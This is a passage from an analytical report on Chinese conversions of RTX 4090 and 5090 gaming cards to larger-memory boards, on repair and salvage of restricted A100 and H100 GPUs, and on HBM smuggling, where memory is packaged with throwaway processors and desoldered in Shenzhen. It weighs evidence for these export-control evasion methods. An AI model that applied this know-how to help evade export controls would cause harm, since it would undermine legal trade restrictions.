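- On both sides, 24 chips × 2 GB = 48 GB, and 24 × 16 lines = 384 lines.

Micron gives the bandwidth of one GDDR6X chip as 84 GB per second, so twelve chips deliver 1,008 GB per second. In a clamshell layout, each chip uses half its data lines and delivers 42 GB per second, so twenty-four chips deliver the same total. The card holds twice as much data but reads it at the same speed, so reading the entire memory takes about 48 milliseconds instead of 24.

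A screenshot in TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* is consistent with this. It shows GPU-Z, a program that displays a card's specifications, listing a 384-bit bus and a bandwidth of just over 1 TB per second. GPU-Z calculates bandwidth from the memory's speed and the bus width, so the screenshot confirms the configuration but not the actual transfer speed.

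The same reasoning gives the doubled capacity of other cards:

| Card | Data lines | Chips on one side | Original capacity | With 2 GB chips on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4080 Super | 256 | 8 | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| RTX 4090 and 4090D | 384 | 12 | 24 GB | 48 GB |
| RTX 5080 | 256 | 8 | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| RTX 5090 | 512 | 16 | 32 GB | 64 GB |

An AI enthusiast found the 32 GB RTX 4080 Super, along with a 48 GB RTX 4090D, for rent at AutoDL, a Chinese cloud provider. Tom's Hardware didn't know who had made the cards and inferred from the chip sizes that the board has memory on both sides. The rentals are fairly good evidence that the memory is real, because customers rent a 32 GB card to use all of its memory and would soon notice if half were missing. Zuhair later reported an RTX 5080 with its memory doubled to 32 GB, in *NVIDIA's RTX 5080 Is Now Being Sold in a "Chunky" 32GB VRAM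 Configuration in China*, so the technique carried over to GDDR7.

### Where the board design came from

The Russian YouTube channel My Computer took apart a blower-style 48 GB RTX 4090 and found twelve memory chips on each side of the board. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* described the board as strongly resembling those of Nvidia's previous generation, particularly the RTX 3090. The RTX 3090 also has places for twenty-four memory chips, because it used 1 GB chips to reach 24 GB, while the RTX 3090 Ti and RTX 4090 have only twelve. That makes the RTX 3090 a natural starting point for a gaming board that holds twenty-four GDDR6X chips, although Tom's Hardware added that it was hard to be certain.

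UNIKO's Hardware (2025), a Chinese-language site that compared several teardown videos, disagreed. The RTX 3090 has a separate power supply, labelled MSVDD, that the RTX 4090 doesn't use, and it lacks the 1.2-volt supply that the RTX 4090 needs. The site thought the layout looked more like the boards in factory-made blower versions of the RTX 4090, and suggested that the designers had combined these with the two-sided memory of the RTX 6000 Ada, Nvidia's 48 GB workstation card.

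This explanation fits the electrical evidence better. A designer can move memory chips around fairly freely but has to give the GPU the power supplies it was made for. heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* describes a card that could not work because someone had put a relabelled RTX 30 series GPU on an Asus RTX 4090 board, and the two generations are wired differently. The likeness to the RTX 3090 is therefore probably limited to where the memory sits.

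The 48 GB cards also use more than one board design. UNIKO's Hardware counted about three power layouts, two of them very similar, and thought the design had gone through several stages of development. The cards have a power target of 450 watts, compared with about 300 for the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card, so an unchanged copy of that card's power circuits would not have been enough. A card's build quality depends on which version the buyer gets.

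### Why the firmware has to match

After soldering, the card won't work until the GPU has a VBIOS that describes its new board. The VBIOS can also hold identifiers such as a serial number.

Gomes's team tested a mismatch between firmware and memory by loading firmware written for the two-sided 48 GB boards onto a second RTX 4090, an ordinary one with 24 GB. The card started and reported 48 GB, although it still had only 24 GB of memory. The team expected it to crash if a program tried to use more than that.

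A card can start even if its firmware describes the board incorrectly, so a screenshot of the card's capacity is weak evidence of which memory chips are soldered to it. To be sure, a buyer has to fill the memory with data and read it back, or take off the cooler and count the chips.

According to Tom's Hardware, the firmware for larger memories developed from a repair trick that enthusiasts discovered on the RTX 20 series, switching off a faulty memory channel. Modders later realised that they could also change the settings to declare more memory, provided they had a board with the extra chips.

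Accounts of VIK-on's conversion differ on who loaded the firmware. Tom's Hardware reports that he did it himself, while Harper writes that the board arrived with firmware for 48 GB already on it. If boards come with firmware, a small workshop needs less skill, because it can leave the firmware to its supplier and concentrate on soldering.

UNIKO's Hardware reported that the earliest 48 GB cards needed a special version of the driver, the software the operating system uses to control the card, but that this restriction later disappeared. The card in the Russian teardown ran on Nvidia's ordinary GeForce drivers.

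### Claims of 96 GB cards

Sellers and news sites have also described an RTX 4090 or 4090D with 96 GB. TweakTown called the 48 GB and 96 GB versions very popular in China but gave no evidence for the 96 GB version. A two-sided board has places for twenty-four memory chips, so each chip would need to hold 4 GB to reach 96 GB. Micron, the only company that mass-produces GDDR6X, lists it in 8 and 16 gigabit (1 and 2 GB) chips.

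Switching to plain GDDR6 would not solve the problem. The industry standard allows chips of up to 4 GB, but the largest in Micron's design guide hold 2 GB. Putting four chips on each set of lines would not work either, because the datasheet has no setting narrower than half width. The 96 GB RTX 4090 is best treated as a rumour or a fake unless someone presents a card and counts its chips. Gomes's experiment suggests that a seller could easily fake a convincing screenshot.

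The RTX 5090's 512-bit bus allows thirty-two memory chips on a two-sided board, and GDDR7 comes in 3 GB chips, so the card could hold 32 × 3 = 96 GB. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* reported such a card from a Shenzhen manufacturer, Suqiao, and described it as technically plausible. Nvidia already makes a card with this much memory from the same generation of chips. The price is a reason for caution, because it was about a third lower than that of an ordinary RTX 5090 in the United States.

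Two months later another one appeared on Goofish, inside a complete PC. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) reported sixteen Samsung chips of 3 GB each, which add up to 48 GB. If the 96 GB claim is true, the other sixteen must be on the back of the board. VIK-on thought the card was really based on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q, a workstation card that ships with 96 GB.

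That could mean that someone copied the workstation board and fitted an RTX 5090 GPU, or that the whole card is a workstation model sold under another name. Copying seems more likely, because the genuine workstation card costs at least €16,500 and a seller would gain nothing by passing it off as a cheaper one. Either way, the memory chips exist and their capacities add up to the claimed total, which can't be said of the 96 GB RTX 4090.

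An earlier rumour described an RTX 5090 with 128 GB of memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted* reported it and explained how factories use two-sided boards and matching firmware. A board with places for 32 memory chips would need 4 GB chips to reach that total, and Tom's Hardware classed the claim as absurd.

### Testing under load, and how many cards fail

The last step is to test the card while it is hot. TweakTown reported that workers in the 2023 workshop ran the converted RTX 4090s through FurMark, which pushes a GPU close to its maximum power, as well as the 3DMark graphics benchmark and several AI programs. Heat makes the board and packages expand, which can open a joint that worked when cold. The AI programs also test the memory as the customer will use it, at least if the model is large enough to fill it.

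My Computer ran a demanding graphics test on the 48 GB card for half an hour. The GPU held about 2.7 GHz at 70 °C, and the memory reached 86 °C. The fan turned at more than 5,000 revolutions per minute and produced 65 decibels. The reviewer thought the board was well designed, with sturdy power circuits and good thermal pads on the rear memory. However, he got the card from a shop that sells it, and a half-hour test is too short to show whether a joint will last a year.

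Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation* describes a much worse example. A customer tried to revive a dead 48 GB card by feeding it 21 volts at 21 amperes, then sent it to Tony, an American repairer whose channel is Northwest Repair. Tony found a flimsy bracket that barely cooled the memory on the back. He traced the main fault to a shorted transistor in the circuit that steps 12 volts down for the memory. The short sent the full 12 volts into memory chips designed for less than 2, which destroyed several of them and damaged the GPU.

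The measurements reported in the article point to the transistor, not to the broken traces inside the board that its headline blames. They don't show how much damage the customer had done before Tony saw the card. Tony called 48 GB cards unreliable, and he has repaired enough graphics cards for his opinion to be worth considering, but repairers mostly see the ones that break. His case does show that, however skilled the soldering, a cheap part on the new board can destroy a harvested GPU that survived the move.

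Nobody seems to have published the share of donor cards that end up as working converted cards. The closest figure is from Kingsheng PCBA, a Chinese assembly company that advertises a success rate above 98 percent for BGA rework in general. The sentence with that claim still contains a template placeholder where the company's name should be. An older comparison in Assembly Magazine found that two common rework methods performed well except in first-pass yield, the share of jobs that succeed at the first attempt.

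Even a 98 percent success rate per package would be poor for this kind of work, because one conversion involves so many packages. At that rate, moving a GPU and twelve memory chips produces a working card at the first attempt only 77 percent of the time (0.98¹³). For a 48 GB card with twenty-five packages, the figure is 60 percent. Workshops can redo a bad memory joint or replace a $24 chip, so their final yield should be higher, but each repair adds another round of heating.

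Ruined GPUs are the expensive failures. At the factory that took apart 4,000 cards in December 2023, ruining 1 percent of the GPUs would have meant losing 40 chips, worth about $48,000 at the earlier rough estimate of $1,200 each. A factory of that size has good reason to count its failures carefully and keep the count private.

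## What can be salvaged from retired data-center hardware

Workshops rebuild gaming cards to fit servers. Data-center GPUs such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 already fit, so people who salvage them mostly want to get them running again, in the same kind of machine or a cheaper one.

The memory's position also changes the work, because the HBM in an A100 or H100 moves with the GPU package. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) explains that each HBM stack consists of several memory dies joined by vertical connections through the silicon, and that the stacks sit beside the GPU on a shared layer called an interposer.

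That leaves one package to solder, though a large one with many joints, instead of the thirteen or twenty-five on a converted RTX 4090. But a repairer can't swap a bad memory chip for a $24 replacement, as they could on a gaming card.

### Server modules on adapter boards

Nvidia sells the A100 in two forms, both listed in Lenovo Press' guide for server buyers, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A100 PCIe 4.0 GPU*. One is a card for a PCIe slot, the standard expansion slot in servers and desktop PCs. The other is a module that plugs into a board holding four GPUs, using a format called SXM that provides more power and faster connections than a PCIe slot. The SXM socket changes between generations. Wikipedia's *SXM (socket)* lists SXM4 for the A100's generation and SXM5 for the H100's. The V100, a data-center GPU from 2017, came as an SXM2 module.

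A retired PCIe card can go straight into another computer. An SXM module needs a socket that ordinary motherboards don't have, but removing it takes no soldering. The GPU stays on its original small board, so it avoids the repeated heating that shortens the life of a harvested gaming chip.

Adapter boards supply the missing socket. In *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket*, bbenchoff examined a board sold on Chinese websites that puts one SXM2 module in a PCIe slot. It has a connector for the module, two six-pin power sockets, a fan-control circuit and little else, so the module must do its own voltage conversion. Using a multimeter to test which contacts were connected, bbenchoff worked out most of the wiring, then published the files needed to build another. This makes the adapter far easier to copy than the replacement board for an RTX 4090.

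The adapter leaves out the module's second connector, which carries NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. This hardly matters for an AI model that fits on one GPU, but it slows down work that several GPUs share. Counting both directions, NVLink on a V100 moves up to 300 GB per second, while a PCIe slot of that generation moves about 32 GB per second.

Sellers also offer boards that keep the fast connection. Alibaba's *V100 SXM2 4-Card GPU Baseboard* lists a board that takes four V100 modules and supposedly runs NVLink at full speed. The listing is weak evidence that the board performs as described. It gives the application as gaming and includes a DVI monitor socket among the ports, so the seller doesn't seem to have filled in the details carefully.

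Adapters for newer modules would matter more for export controls, because the US restrictions of 2022 named the A100 and H100 but not the V100. Network Outlet's *NVIDIA Tesla A100 80 GB SXM4 GPU* offers a single used and tested module, so A100 modules are sold separately from their servers. The buyer might only want a spare for a server of the same type. Using the module elsewhere requires cooling it as well as connecting it, because it draws 400 watts and relies on the server's fans.

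Zuhair reported in *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA’s Top H100 AI GPUs* that a Chinese-made adapter for the H100 had surfaced online. It would turn a module into a card one or two slots wide. Zuhair wrote that H100s "might now be usable" in ordinary motherboards, and that caution is reasonable because people have seen the adapter but not necessarily tested it.

### Repair shops and dead boards

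Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective GPUs under a warranty of about three years. It can't legally repair or replace restricted GPUs in China, so owners there turn to independent shops. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, estimates that around a dozen firms do these repairs, based on interviews with two of them in Shenzhen. Those two mostly fix H100s, along with A100s and other chips.

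One of the two firms had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month and has a room for 256 servers where it can test the repaired chips under conditions like those in a customer's data center. The other switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them and can handle up to 200 a month. Industry sources told Reuters that some A100s and H100s in China had run around the clock for years, and that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

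Repairing a GPU costs much less than replacing it. The larger firm charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, while TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives black-market prices of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100 and $20,000 to $30,000 for an A100. The most expensive repair costs about 6 percent as much as the cheapest H100. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". At these prices, the economic claim is hard to believe, provided the repaired GPU lasts.

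A failed H100 module may be worth keeping because its GPU may still work. If a power transistor fails, the module won't start, and its owner might reasonably write it off. But the transistor is on the board, outside the package, so the GPU and its memory may be undamaged. Shilov, in *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*, thinks the Chinese repair shops can probably replace transistors, capacitors and inductors, fix damaged pins and resolder GPU packages. Replacing the transistor would then restore a controlled chip that the owner's records list as dead. If the board were beyond repair, a shop could in principle move the package to a module whose own GPU had failed, making one working module from two.

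Some dead boards also have a damaged chip. A shorted transistor had damaged the GPU on the 48 GB gaming card that Northwest Repair examined. Shilov says that a cracked die, or an interposer whose layers have separated, is impossible to repair but relatively rare. He gives no failure rates, and a shop has to test each board to identify its fault.

Gamers Nexus found independent Chinese repair shops that salvage valuable silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs. It does not consider these shops part of the black market as such, because they repair whatever customers bring in and only some of it is export-controlled. Reuters notes that buying, selling and repairing these GPUs is legal in China.

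It is less clear whether the salvaged silicon came from data-center hardware. Gamers Nexus also reports that the shops modify the parts by hand to give them more memory than Nvidia's own products have. That is possible with an RTX 4090, which is also under US controls, but not with an A100 or H100, so at least some of the "banned GPUs" in this account were probably gaming cards.

The evidence that workshops move A100 or H100 packages to other boards is thin. For gaming cards, there are factory videos, teardowns in which people counted the memory chips, and one manager's monthly total. For data-center GPUs, there is an account from Gamers Nexus that may largely concern gaming cards, and Shilov's judgement that shops can probably resolder a package. The repair trade is better documented, but the two firms' combined capacity of 700 GPUs a month is weak evidence of harvesting because it includes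 jobs as simple as replacing a fan.

Secrecy may explain some of this gap. Reuters' sources refused to be named, even though their work is legal in China, because they didn't want attention from either government. There is also less reason to move an H100's chip to a new board. A gaming card needs a new board before it suits a crowded server, while an H100 needs one only if its own is beyond repair.

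### Whether anyone can recover the HBM

HBM would be worth recovering on its own. Grunewald and Akula, who worked on the subject at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimate that it makes up half the production cost of an AI chip. Chinese chip designers are short of it, and Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of the main Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs, needs eight stacks of HBM.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau argued that HBM provides the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models and supercomputers need. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions.

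The control depends on bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, a separate stack needs a licence for export to China if it exceeds 2 GB per second per square millimetre. A technical note excludes HBM that shares a package with a processor if processing is the package's "dominant function". Officials judge such a package by its computing performance instead. However, a stack stays under the control if the only other chip attached to it is a memory interface.

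Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) alleged in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, published in April by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that companies were exploiting the exclusion. They wrote that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying a type of HBM called HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip design company, and that Faraday had the packaging company SPIL mount the memory next to a cheap processor. Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could unsolder the HBM. Patel et al. thought the packages used very weak solder with a low melting point to make this easy.

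Their published evidence is circumstantial, mainly a chart showing that CoAsia's revenue rose sharply just after the control took effect. That fits the allegation, but a distributor's revenue can rise for other reasons, and revenue can't show what happened to the packages in China. They introduce the claim about the solder with "we think" and don't present a disassembled package.

Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. According to TechRadar, its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that it is "impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering". Wang knew how his company's packages were made, but he also had a strong motive to deny that anyone could take them apart.

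By September 2025, revenue had returned to normal, so Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed that the shipments had stopped (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). They credited their own disclosures and warned that other smuggling might continue. Grunewald and Akula also say the gap had been contained, but they cite SemiAnalysis, so this isn't independent confirmation. They also thought similar diversion was likely because foreign HBM is much better than anything made in China.

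In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a technique that has begun to catch on among smugglers. Its source is a smuggler who owns a chip design firm, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*. The firm's processors are too weak for data centers, but they give it a reason to order HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, the two South Korean manufacturers. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia join the processors and memory, and the packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors. People then carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots, and workshops in Shenzhen heat the packages, pry off the memory and throw the processors away.

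This is stronger evidence than a revenue chart because the source describes his own business. It also contradicts Wang's claim, at least for packages made with removal in mind. But a smuggler may exaggerate how well his method works, and losses seem to be large. TechRadar relays a Seoul Economic Daily report that failure rates are high and that too much heat, or heating too quickly, can warp or crack the stacks. TechInsights' *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X HBM Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* helps explain the damage. It describes a stack of twelve memory dies, thinner than those in Samsung's HBM2E, joined by tiny solder bumps. The memory in the smuggler's account is HBM3E, which is newer than HBM3.

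Buyers pay enough for HBM stacks to cover many failures. Stan (2026) reports in *HBM smuggling* that a Shenzhen broker quoted about $4,000 a stack, and that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM for its AI chips. By comparison, Grunewald and Akula value the seven million stacks that Chinese companies bought from Samsung in December 2024 at more than $1 billion, or over $140 each. Scarcity doesn't explain the whole difference, because those stacks were older types, but the incentive to smuggle has clearly grown.

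Stockpiling is a simpler explanation than salvage for the foreign HBM found in Chinese chips, so its presence does not show that anyone recovered it from another package. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found older HBM in several Ascend 910Cs, and parts from both Samsung and SK hynix. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and that Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of those stacks.

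Retired GPUs would be another source of HBM, but probably a poor one. An H100 with 80 GB of memory has five working stacks. Even at the $4,000 per stack quoted for newer memory, they would sell for $20,000, less than half the 2025 black-market price of a whole H100, so stripping a working one would lose money. The best candidate would be an H100 with a cracked die, which is worthless as a GPU but may still have good memory. A workshop would have to remove that memory from a package designed to stay together for years. By contrast, SemiAnalysis and The Information both describe new memory that was packaged so it could be removed later.

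## What a converted card can do and what it costs

Moving an RTX 4090's GPU to a new board changes the card's shape and sometimes its memory, but it doesn't make the GPU calculate faster. By Nvidia's figures, a converted RTX 4090 has between a sixth and a third of an H100's peak speed, depending on the kind of arithmetic.

### Speed, memory and power on paper

A neural network mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total. Chips do this faster when the numbers are shorter, so AI developers use 8-bit numbers where they can. The total needs more bits, because a 16-bit total rounds away small additions once it is large. Training therefore commonly uses a 32-bit total, while a finished model can often run with a 16-bit one.

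The table gives peak speeds in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. The link speeds count both directions.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 converted to 48 GB | RTX 5090 | RTX 6000 Ada | H100 (SXM module) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 16-bit total | 661 | 661 | 838 | 729 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit, 32-bit total | 330 | 330 | 419 | 729 | 1,979 |
| 16-bit, 32-bit total | 165 | 165 | 210 | 364 | 989 |
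| Memory | 24 GB | 48 GB | 32 GB | 48 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 1,008 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 960 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Link between cards | PCIe 4.0, 64 GB/s | PCIe 4.0, 64 GB/s | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | PCIe 4.0, 64 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 450 W | 575 W | 300 W | 700 W |

The gaming cards' figures come from Nvidia's 2025 white paper on the RTX 5090's generation, and those for the RTX 6000 Ada from Nvidia's white paper on its workstation cards. Nvidia's product page lists the H100 at 3,958 teraflops of 8-bit work, twice the number in the table, because it assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips weights that developers have set to zero in a fixed pattern. Without sparsity, the speed halves, according to a footnote in Nvidia's H100 datasheet. Nvidia has also advertised the RTX 4090 at 1.3 petaflops (1,300 teraflops) with sparsity. Comparing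 that number with the H100's 1,979, which excludes sparsity, makes the gaming card look twice as fast as it is.

The 48 GB column assumes that the converted card runs at the original speed. This seems reasonable, because the card in the Russian teardown held about 2.7 GHz for half an hour, and Nvidia calculates its peak figures at 2.52 GHz. But the teardown used a graphics test, and an AI program might heat the card differently.

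Nvidia's white papers give conflicting figures for an important measure, the RTX 4090's speed at 8-bit arithmetic with 32-bit running totals. The white paper on the card's generation lists 661 teraflops, the same as with 16-bit totals, while the 2025 white paper lists 330. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because both papers show 16-bit arithmetic running at half speed when the totals are 32-bit.

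The RTX 6000 Ada has the same AD102 die as the gaming card and runs at full speed when it keeps the running total in 32 bits. The die's design therefore doesn't require the gaming card's slower rate, which Nvidia chose for the product. Nobody seems to have reported a conversion that restores the full speed.

### How many H100s 4,000 gaming cards are worth

If all of the roughly 4,000 cards that one factory took apart in December 2023 were RTX 4090s, and every GPU survived, they would equal about 1,335 H100s in peak 8-bit speed with a 16-bit total (4,000 × 660.6 ÷ 1,979). The figure falls to 668 with the 32-bit total common in training, and is also 668 with 16-bit numbers throughout.

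Other parts of the specification give quite different answers:

| Measure | H100s equal to 4,000 RTX 4090s |
|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, 16-bit total | 1,335 |
| 8-bit speed, 32-bit total | 668 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,204 |
| Memory capacity, 24 GB cards | 1,200 |
| Memory capacity, 48 GB cards | 2,400 |
| Bandwidth of the links between cards | 284 |

The cards might match about 1,200 H100s when running models that fit on one card, because the speed of text generation often depends on how fast the GPU can read its memory. For training, 668 H100s is a better starting point, and the true number could be much lower if the cards spend their time waiting for data from each other.

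The sum also leaves out electricity, the servers that hold the cards, and the fact that no chip works at its peak speed all the time. At full power, 4,000 RTX 4090s draw 1.8 megawatts, nearly four times as much as 668 H100s.

### What fits in 48 GB

The memory a model needs depends on how many weights it has and how many bits each one takes. Developers often shorten the weights of a finished model to 8 or 4 bits, which costs some accuracy. These are the largest models whose weights fit on one card, in billions of weights:

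| Bits per weight | 24 GB | 32 GB | 48 GB | 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| 8 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| 4 | 48 | 64 | 96 | 160 |

The practical limits are lower because a running model also needs space for working data, which grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users. A model with 32 billion weights at 8 bits takes 32 GB, and one with 70 billion weights at 4 bits takes 35 GB. Both fit on a 48 GB card with at least 13 GB left for working data, but not on an ordinary RTX 4090 or RTX 5090.

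When one person is using a model, the GPU has to read essentially all of the weights to produce each token, a word or piece of a word. A 48 GB card can read 32 GB of weights in about 32 milliseconds, so it can produce at most 31 tokens a second. A 24 GB card has to leave at least 8 GB in the computer's main memory. Fetching that over PCIe 4.0, at 32 GB per second in one direction, takes a quarter of a second, which limits the card to fewer than four tokens a second. (Some programs let the computer's main processor handle the leftover part instead, but that is slow too.)

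The operator could instead split the model between two 24 GB cards. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested this on RTX 50 series cards and found that a second card made models run only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast. Gemma3-12B, the largest of them, gained the least. The paper attributes this to memory bandwidth, but two cards have twice the bandwidth of one, so traffic between them seems a likelier cause. A single 48 GB card avoids that traffic and takes up half as many slots.

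Extra memory helps less with training, because training needs space for much more than the weights. AdamW, a standard training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight. Together these take 8 bytes by default, according to *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025), a paper on software for training models on gaming cards. The weight itself and its gradient (the correction calculated at each step) take 2 bytes each, making 12 bytes per weight. A 24 GB card can therefore hold this data for a model with 2 billion weights, and a 48 GB card for one with 4 billion. Both models are small by current standards, so with either card most developers would have to spread the job over several cards or use main memory.

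Slow main memory is also less of a problem for training. The layers run in a known order, so the program can fetch the next one while the GPU processes thousands of tokens on the current one. Schultheis and Alistarh used this approach to train a model with 7 billion weights on a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, with about 54 GB of data in main memory. When a model answers one person, the GPU processes only one token at a time, so the transfer takes far longer than the calculation and the GPU sits idle.

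### Linking gaming cards together

Neither the RTX 4090 nor the RTX 5090 has NVLink, so data must travel between cards over PCIe. Schultheis and Alistarh point out that recent gaming cards can't send data directly to each other over PCIe. Instead, one card copies the data into the computer's main memory, and the other reads it from there.

In the simplest form of multi-card training, each card holds a copy of the model and works on different text. The cards then combine their gradients. For a model with 7 billion weights, the 16-bit gradients total 14 GB. Moving them once in one direction takes about 0.44 seconds over PCIe 4.0 and 0.03 seconds over an H100's NVLink. A cluster can offset some of this delay by doing more calculation between exchanges, but the benefit is limited because very large batches of text make each training step less useful.

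Converted cards can look worse beside an H100 than beside the alternatives their buyers actually have. The RTX 6000 Ada, for example, also lacks NVLink, according to Lenovo Press. Like a converted RTX 4090, it has 48 GB of memory and a PCIe 4.0 connection, but it calculates more than twice as fast in training and uses a third less power.

Nvidia's software licence is another obstacle, because in 2017 the company banned the use of its GeForce drivers in data centers, except for blockchain work. But the ban is only a contract term, and the 48 GB card in the Russian teardown ran on ordinary GeForce drivers. A Chinese workshop's customers have little reason to fear that Nvidia will inspect their servers.

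### Measured training results

Small groups of gaming cards can train models quite efficiently with suitable software. Schultheis and Alistarh put four RTX 4090s in one workstation and trained a model with 14 billion weights at 7,800 tokens per second, which they report as 54 percent of the cards' peak speed. Training a model with 32 billion weights reached 51 percent, while L40S cards, a data-center product, reached only 29 percent.

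Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so 7,800 tokens per second is roughly 164 teraflops per card. That is about half of 330 and a quarter of 661, so the researchers also took the lower of Nvidia's figures as the RTX 4090's peak. The higher estimate of 1,335 H100s is therefore a poor guide to training.

Although the workstation is efficient, it is slow for training a language model from scratch. At 7,800 tokens per second, it would need more than five years to process 1.4 trillion tokens, a modest amount of text for that purpose. Four cards are better suited to adapting an existing model to a new task.

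The best evidence for a real cluster comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 2 billion weights from scratch on RTX 5090s. They used 24 cards for the first 439 billion tokens and 96 cards for another 960 billion, with most of the heavy arithmetic done in 8-bit numbers. The whole run took 17.6 days and 22,514 GPU-hours. They put the cost at about $6,900, or roughly 31 cents per GPU-hour. In their tests, the model performed almost as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024.

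Luo and colleagues estimate that training Llama-3.2-3B, a somewhat larger model from Meta, would cost over $1.5 million. The cards account for only part of that difference. They also credit 8-bit training, a better optimizer and careful choice and ordering of the text, all of which would also make training on H100s less expensive. Their $6,900 figure covers only the hours of active training for one model, not the experiments that led to the method.

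The team also reported that each card processed about 20,300 tokens per second in a cluster of 24 but about 16,200 in a cluster of 96, a drop of 20 percent. Communication between the cards is the most likely cause, but it may not explain the whole drop because the team also changed how it divided the work between them.

A model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, would need a hundred times the computing, or about 2.25 million GPU-hours. On 4,000 RTX 5090s, that would take about 23 days if each card worked as efficiently as in the Tsinghua run. Efficiency would probably be lower, because the larger model would have to be split between cards and the cluster would be more than 40 times as big. Even at a quarter of the efficiency, the job would take about three months, which a determined company could accept.

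Software matters at least as much as the number of cards. In *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) updated one block of weights at a time, so the cards needed far less memory. This cut the cost of training a model with 7 billion weights to about 33 percent of the cost of ordinary training on clusters of A100s or the similar A800s, and to 2.6 percent on RTX 4090s. The saving on RTX 4090s is larger mainly because ordinary training runs so badly on them, so it is weaker evidence of how they compare with A100s when both use the better method.

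Main memory can also make up for cards with little memory, but a server needs a lot of it. The RTX 4090 server in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) had eight cards with 192 GB in total, and 800 GB of main memory for data that the cards couldn't hold.

These results should mostly apply to converted cards, which have the same GPU and the same PCIe connection. But the experiments can't establish whether a few thousand converted cards would run together for months, and no one has published a test of that.

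### The desktop chips that ByteDance tested

On 2 December 2026, The Information reported that Chinese AI companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, had found they could train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia desktop chips. Liu's article, *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training*, cited three people with direct knowledge of the matter.

The "desktop chips" are new workstation cards, not converted gaming cards. 정 (2026), in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*, identifies them as the RTX PRO 5500, which Nvidia released in September 2026 and can sell in China under US export rules, so the companies can get them without conversion or smuggling. 정 says the tests were at an early stage and involved pretraining, the first and most demanding part of training, for small models. The article doesn't give the number of cards, the size of the models or the speed.

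The report is therefore no evidence that ByteDance uses harvested chips. It supports the idea that large groups of desktop cards can train small models, which the Tsinghua results had already shown for 96 gaming cards. The three sources presumably had access to results that the companies haven't published, but "small" could cover a wide range of models, and early tests may miss problems that arise in a long training run.

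Chinese companies want the card. In October, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million. Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of those orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards. By December, according to 정, orders in China had passed 10 million, and Nvidia planned to make 6 million over the next one to two years. These totals probably overstate how many cards the buyers would pay for, because buyers who expect to receive a fraction of what they order have good reason to order too much.

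Smaller firms are buying too. Weimob, a Chinese company that sells commerce and marketing software, plans to set up a cluster of roughly 5,000 RTX PRO 5500s and lease out the spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). This kind of customer might otherwise have considered converted cards. The new card could take business from the workshops if Nvidia delivers it in large numbers, but it could bring them more business if most orders go unfilled.

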